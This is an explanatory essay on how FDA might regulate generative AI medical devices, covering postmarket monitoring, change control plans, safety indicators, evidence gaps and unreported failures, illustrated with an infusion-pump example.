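The comparison with doctors has a weakness. An examiner can infer from a few good answers that a candidate will manage related questions, because people with one skill tend to have related ones. A language model may handle a rare disease well and then get a unit conversion wrong. FDA's list includes unit conversions and weight-based doses, but each test covers only a weakness somebody has thought of.

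FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for drift. FDA does not say how much monitoring would make up for a given amount of missing evidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA also has not said what scrutiny each part of the grid would bring. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

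### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with a wide variety of advice.

Innolitics, which had planned to comment, wants FDA to accept the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a device on one population, whereas monitoring continues and can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that the change would give FDA more evidence and save money for device makers, which are Innolitics's customers. Monitoring can find things that no trial would, but by the time it finds a dangerous fault, far more patients may be using the device than the few hundred volunteers in a trial.

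The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to plan evidence but opposes making them a new system for classifying devices. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two makers could place the same device differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt makers to design with the category in mind rather than the risk. It prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions to assessments of general "competency". The Chamber has the better argument here, because a safety case needs claims specific enough that a test could show them to be false.

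Healthcare providers are more concerned about responsibility. Provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). That is fair for the model itself, which a hospital cannot inspect, but a pump maker can't see whether a nurse has mounted the pump too high. Kallur reports that the American Medical Association would assign accountability according to each party's control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, which would divide the work sensibly between manufacturers and hospitals.

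Healthcare Dive reports that when FDA previously asked about monitoring, patients called for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules.

FDA has not yet turned the comments into guidance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". On 3 November, Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, still described the policy as a plan. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

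### Agreeing on changes in advance

Monitoring is of little use if the maker can't act on the results, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. A predetermined change control plan removes this need for changes the maker can foresee. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effects, and FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as each passes the agreed tests. FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them.

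For the pump, a plan might let the maker retrain a learned alarm rule on data from new wards. Each new version would have to sound the alarm within 60 seconds in 300 clamp tests at 39 ml/h, and catch every blockage the old version caught. Changing the sensor or extending use to children would fall outside the plan.

Not all the evidence from an old version applies to a new one, even if the new one passes the agreed tests. For a retrained network, 300 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, even if the old version had 30,000 uses without a failure. The release plan should therefore require a small first stage for each version. It should also require fresh tests, because the maker may have tried many versions on the old ones.

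Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device built on another company's model can change when that company updates the model. FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. Innolitics has suggested repeating a performance test every night, but a contract that fixes the model's version would be safer, because a nightly test can only find a change after patients may have been exposed to it.

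### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses monitoring to check the claims in a safety case. Each of its safety performance indicators pairs a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, this shows that a particular claim in the case no longer holds.

The pump's safety case claims that an alarm within 60 seconds leaves staff enough time to act. Suppose this claim assumes that nurses answer 95 per cent of alarms within two minutes. The pump records when the alarm sounds and when somebody presses the acknowledge key, so the maker can check the assumption. If nurses answered only 900 of the last 1,000 alarms in time, the assumption is almost certainly false, because at a true rate of 95 per cent the number would rarely fall below about 936 by chance. The maker then has to respond, even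 if no patient has been harmed.

Such an indicator gives results much sooner than counting injuries, because alarms are common and injuries are rare. But it can mislead, because nurses who are tired of false alarms may press the key promptly without looking at the line. The indicator would then improve as care got worse.

### How often the later evidence arrives

The case for releasing a system early depends on someone collecting the missing evidence afterwards. For a study published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. This account draws on HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices*, and some of the figures below come from 2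 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised AI devices | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a matching peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Even the three studies that measured health outcomes had modest samples and little geographic variety, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*.

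The other devices may still have been tested. RAPS (2025) reports that a different study found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 AI devices at the time of clearance. Many of the 1,357 devices only measure or highlight something in an image, and a trial of death rates would be a poor way to test them. Devices that FDA cleared in late 2025 had also had little time to produce results. Most devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. As AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* points out, this route does not require proof that patients do better.

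So the study mostly shows what happens when nobody has to produce later evidence. Cases where FDA does require it are a fairer test of the promise. In 2015, Rathi and colleagues examined such requirements for high-risk devices, with or without AI, that FDA had approved in 2010 and 2011. Of 33 studies that FDA had required after approval, only six were complete. Some of the others were long studies still under way, but patients were using the devices in the meantime.

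Epocrates reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in stages. Makers would test a device on representative past data before clearance, study it in real clinical work around the time of clearance, and run outcome trials at several centres afterwards. An expiry date on the clearance would make those trials much harder to postpone.

### Failures that nobody reports

A clean record may only mean that failures went unreported. If a share r of failures reaches the maker, then n uses without a report give an upper bound of

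3 / (r × n).

If hospitals report only one in ten alarms that fail to sound, 3,000 uses without a report support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate, rather than 0.1 per cent. The next stage, if it were the same size, could then bring up to 30 expected failures, and the maker would hear about three of them.

A reporting rate of one in ten may be optimistic. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office estimated that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached FDA. Reporting rules have tightened since, but AI adds a difficulty. The American Hospital Association has told FDA that the agency's reporting tool only has categories for malfunctions, injury or death. A model that slowly becomes less accurate on a hospital's patients may fit none of these categories, and the decline may not be visible in any single case.

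Automatic logs help only partly. The pump can record an alarm that sounded late, but if it never detected the blockage, the log will look normal. The maker can send technicians to inspect a random sample of infusions. It can also estimate r by staging faults on spare pumps and counting how many the ward reports. If staff know about the exercise, the estimate will be too high.

### Patients and bystanders who did not volunteer

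People in a clinical trial agree to take part after hearing about the risks, and a committee outside the company can usually stop it. Patients using a newly released pump have not given this kind of consent, although the maker is learning from them in much the same way. Bystanders have even less say. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who had not agreed to take part in the test.

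The best argument for early release is that people also die while a release is delayed. Kalra and Groves estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This is persuasive if the cars really are 10 per cent safer, but the estimate assumes that improvement, and confirming it from death rates would take billions of miles of driving. The argument for releasing a new medical pump early is stronger for patients who have no good alternative than for those whose current pump works well.

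Early release also saves the maker money on studies and lets it start selling sooner, while the first patients bear the extra risk. At a minimum, the maker should tell hospitals and patients which evidence is missing, compensate anyone it harms, and give somebody outside the company the power to stop the release.

The maker can collect some evidence without adding risk. It can run a new alarm rule in shadow mode on pumps where the old alarm still protects the patient, then compare when each would have sounded. Shadow mode is less informative for a network that sets the dose. The patient receives the dose that somebody else chose, so the test doesn't show how the network's dose would have affected the patient's condition an hour later.
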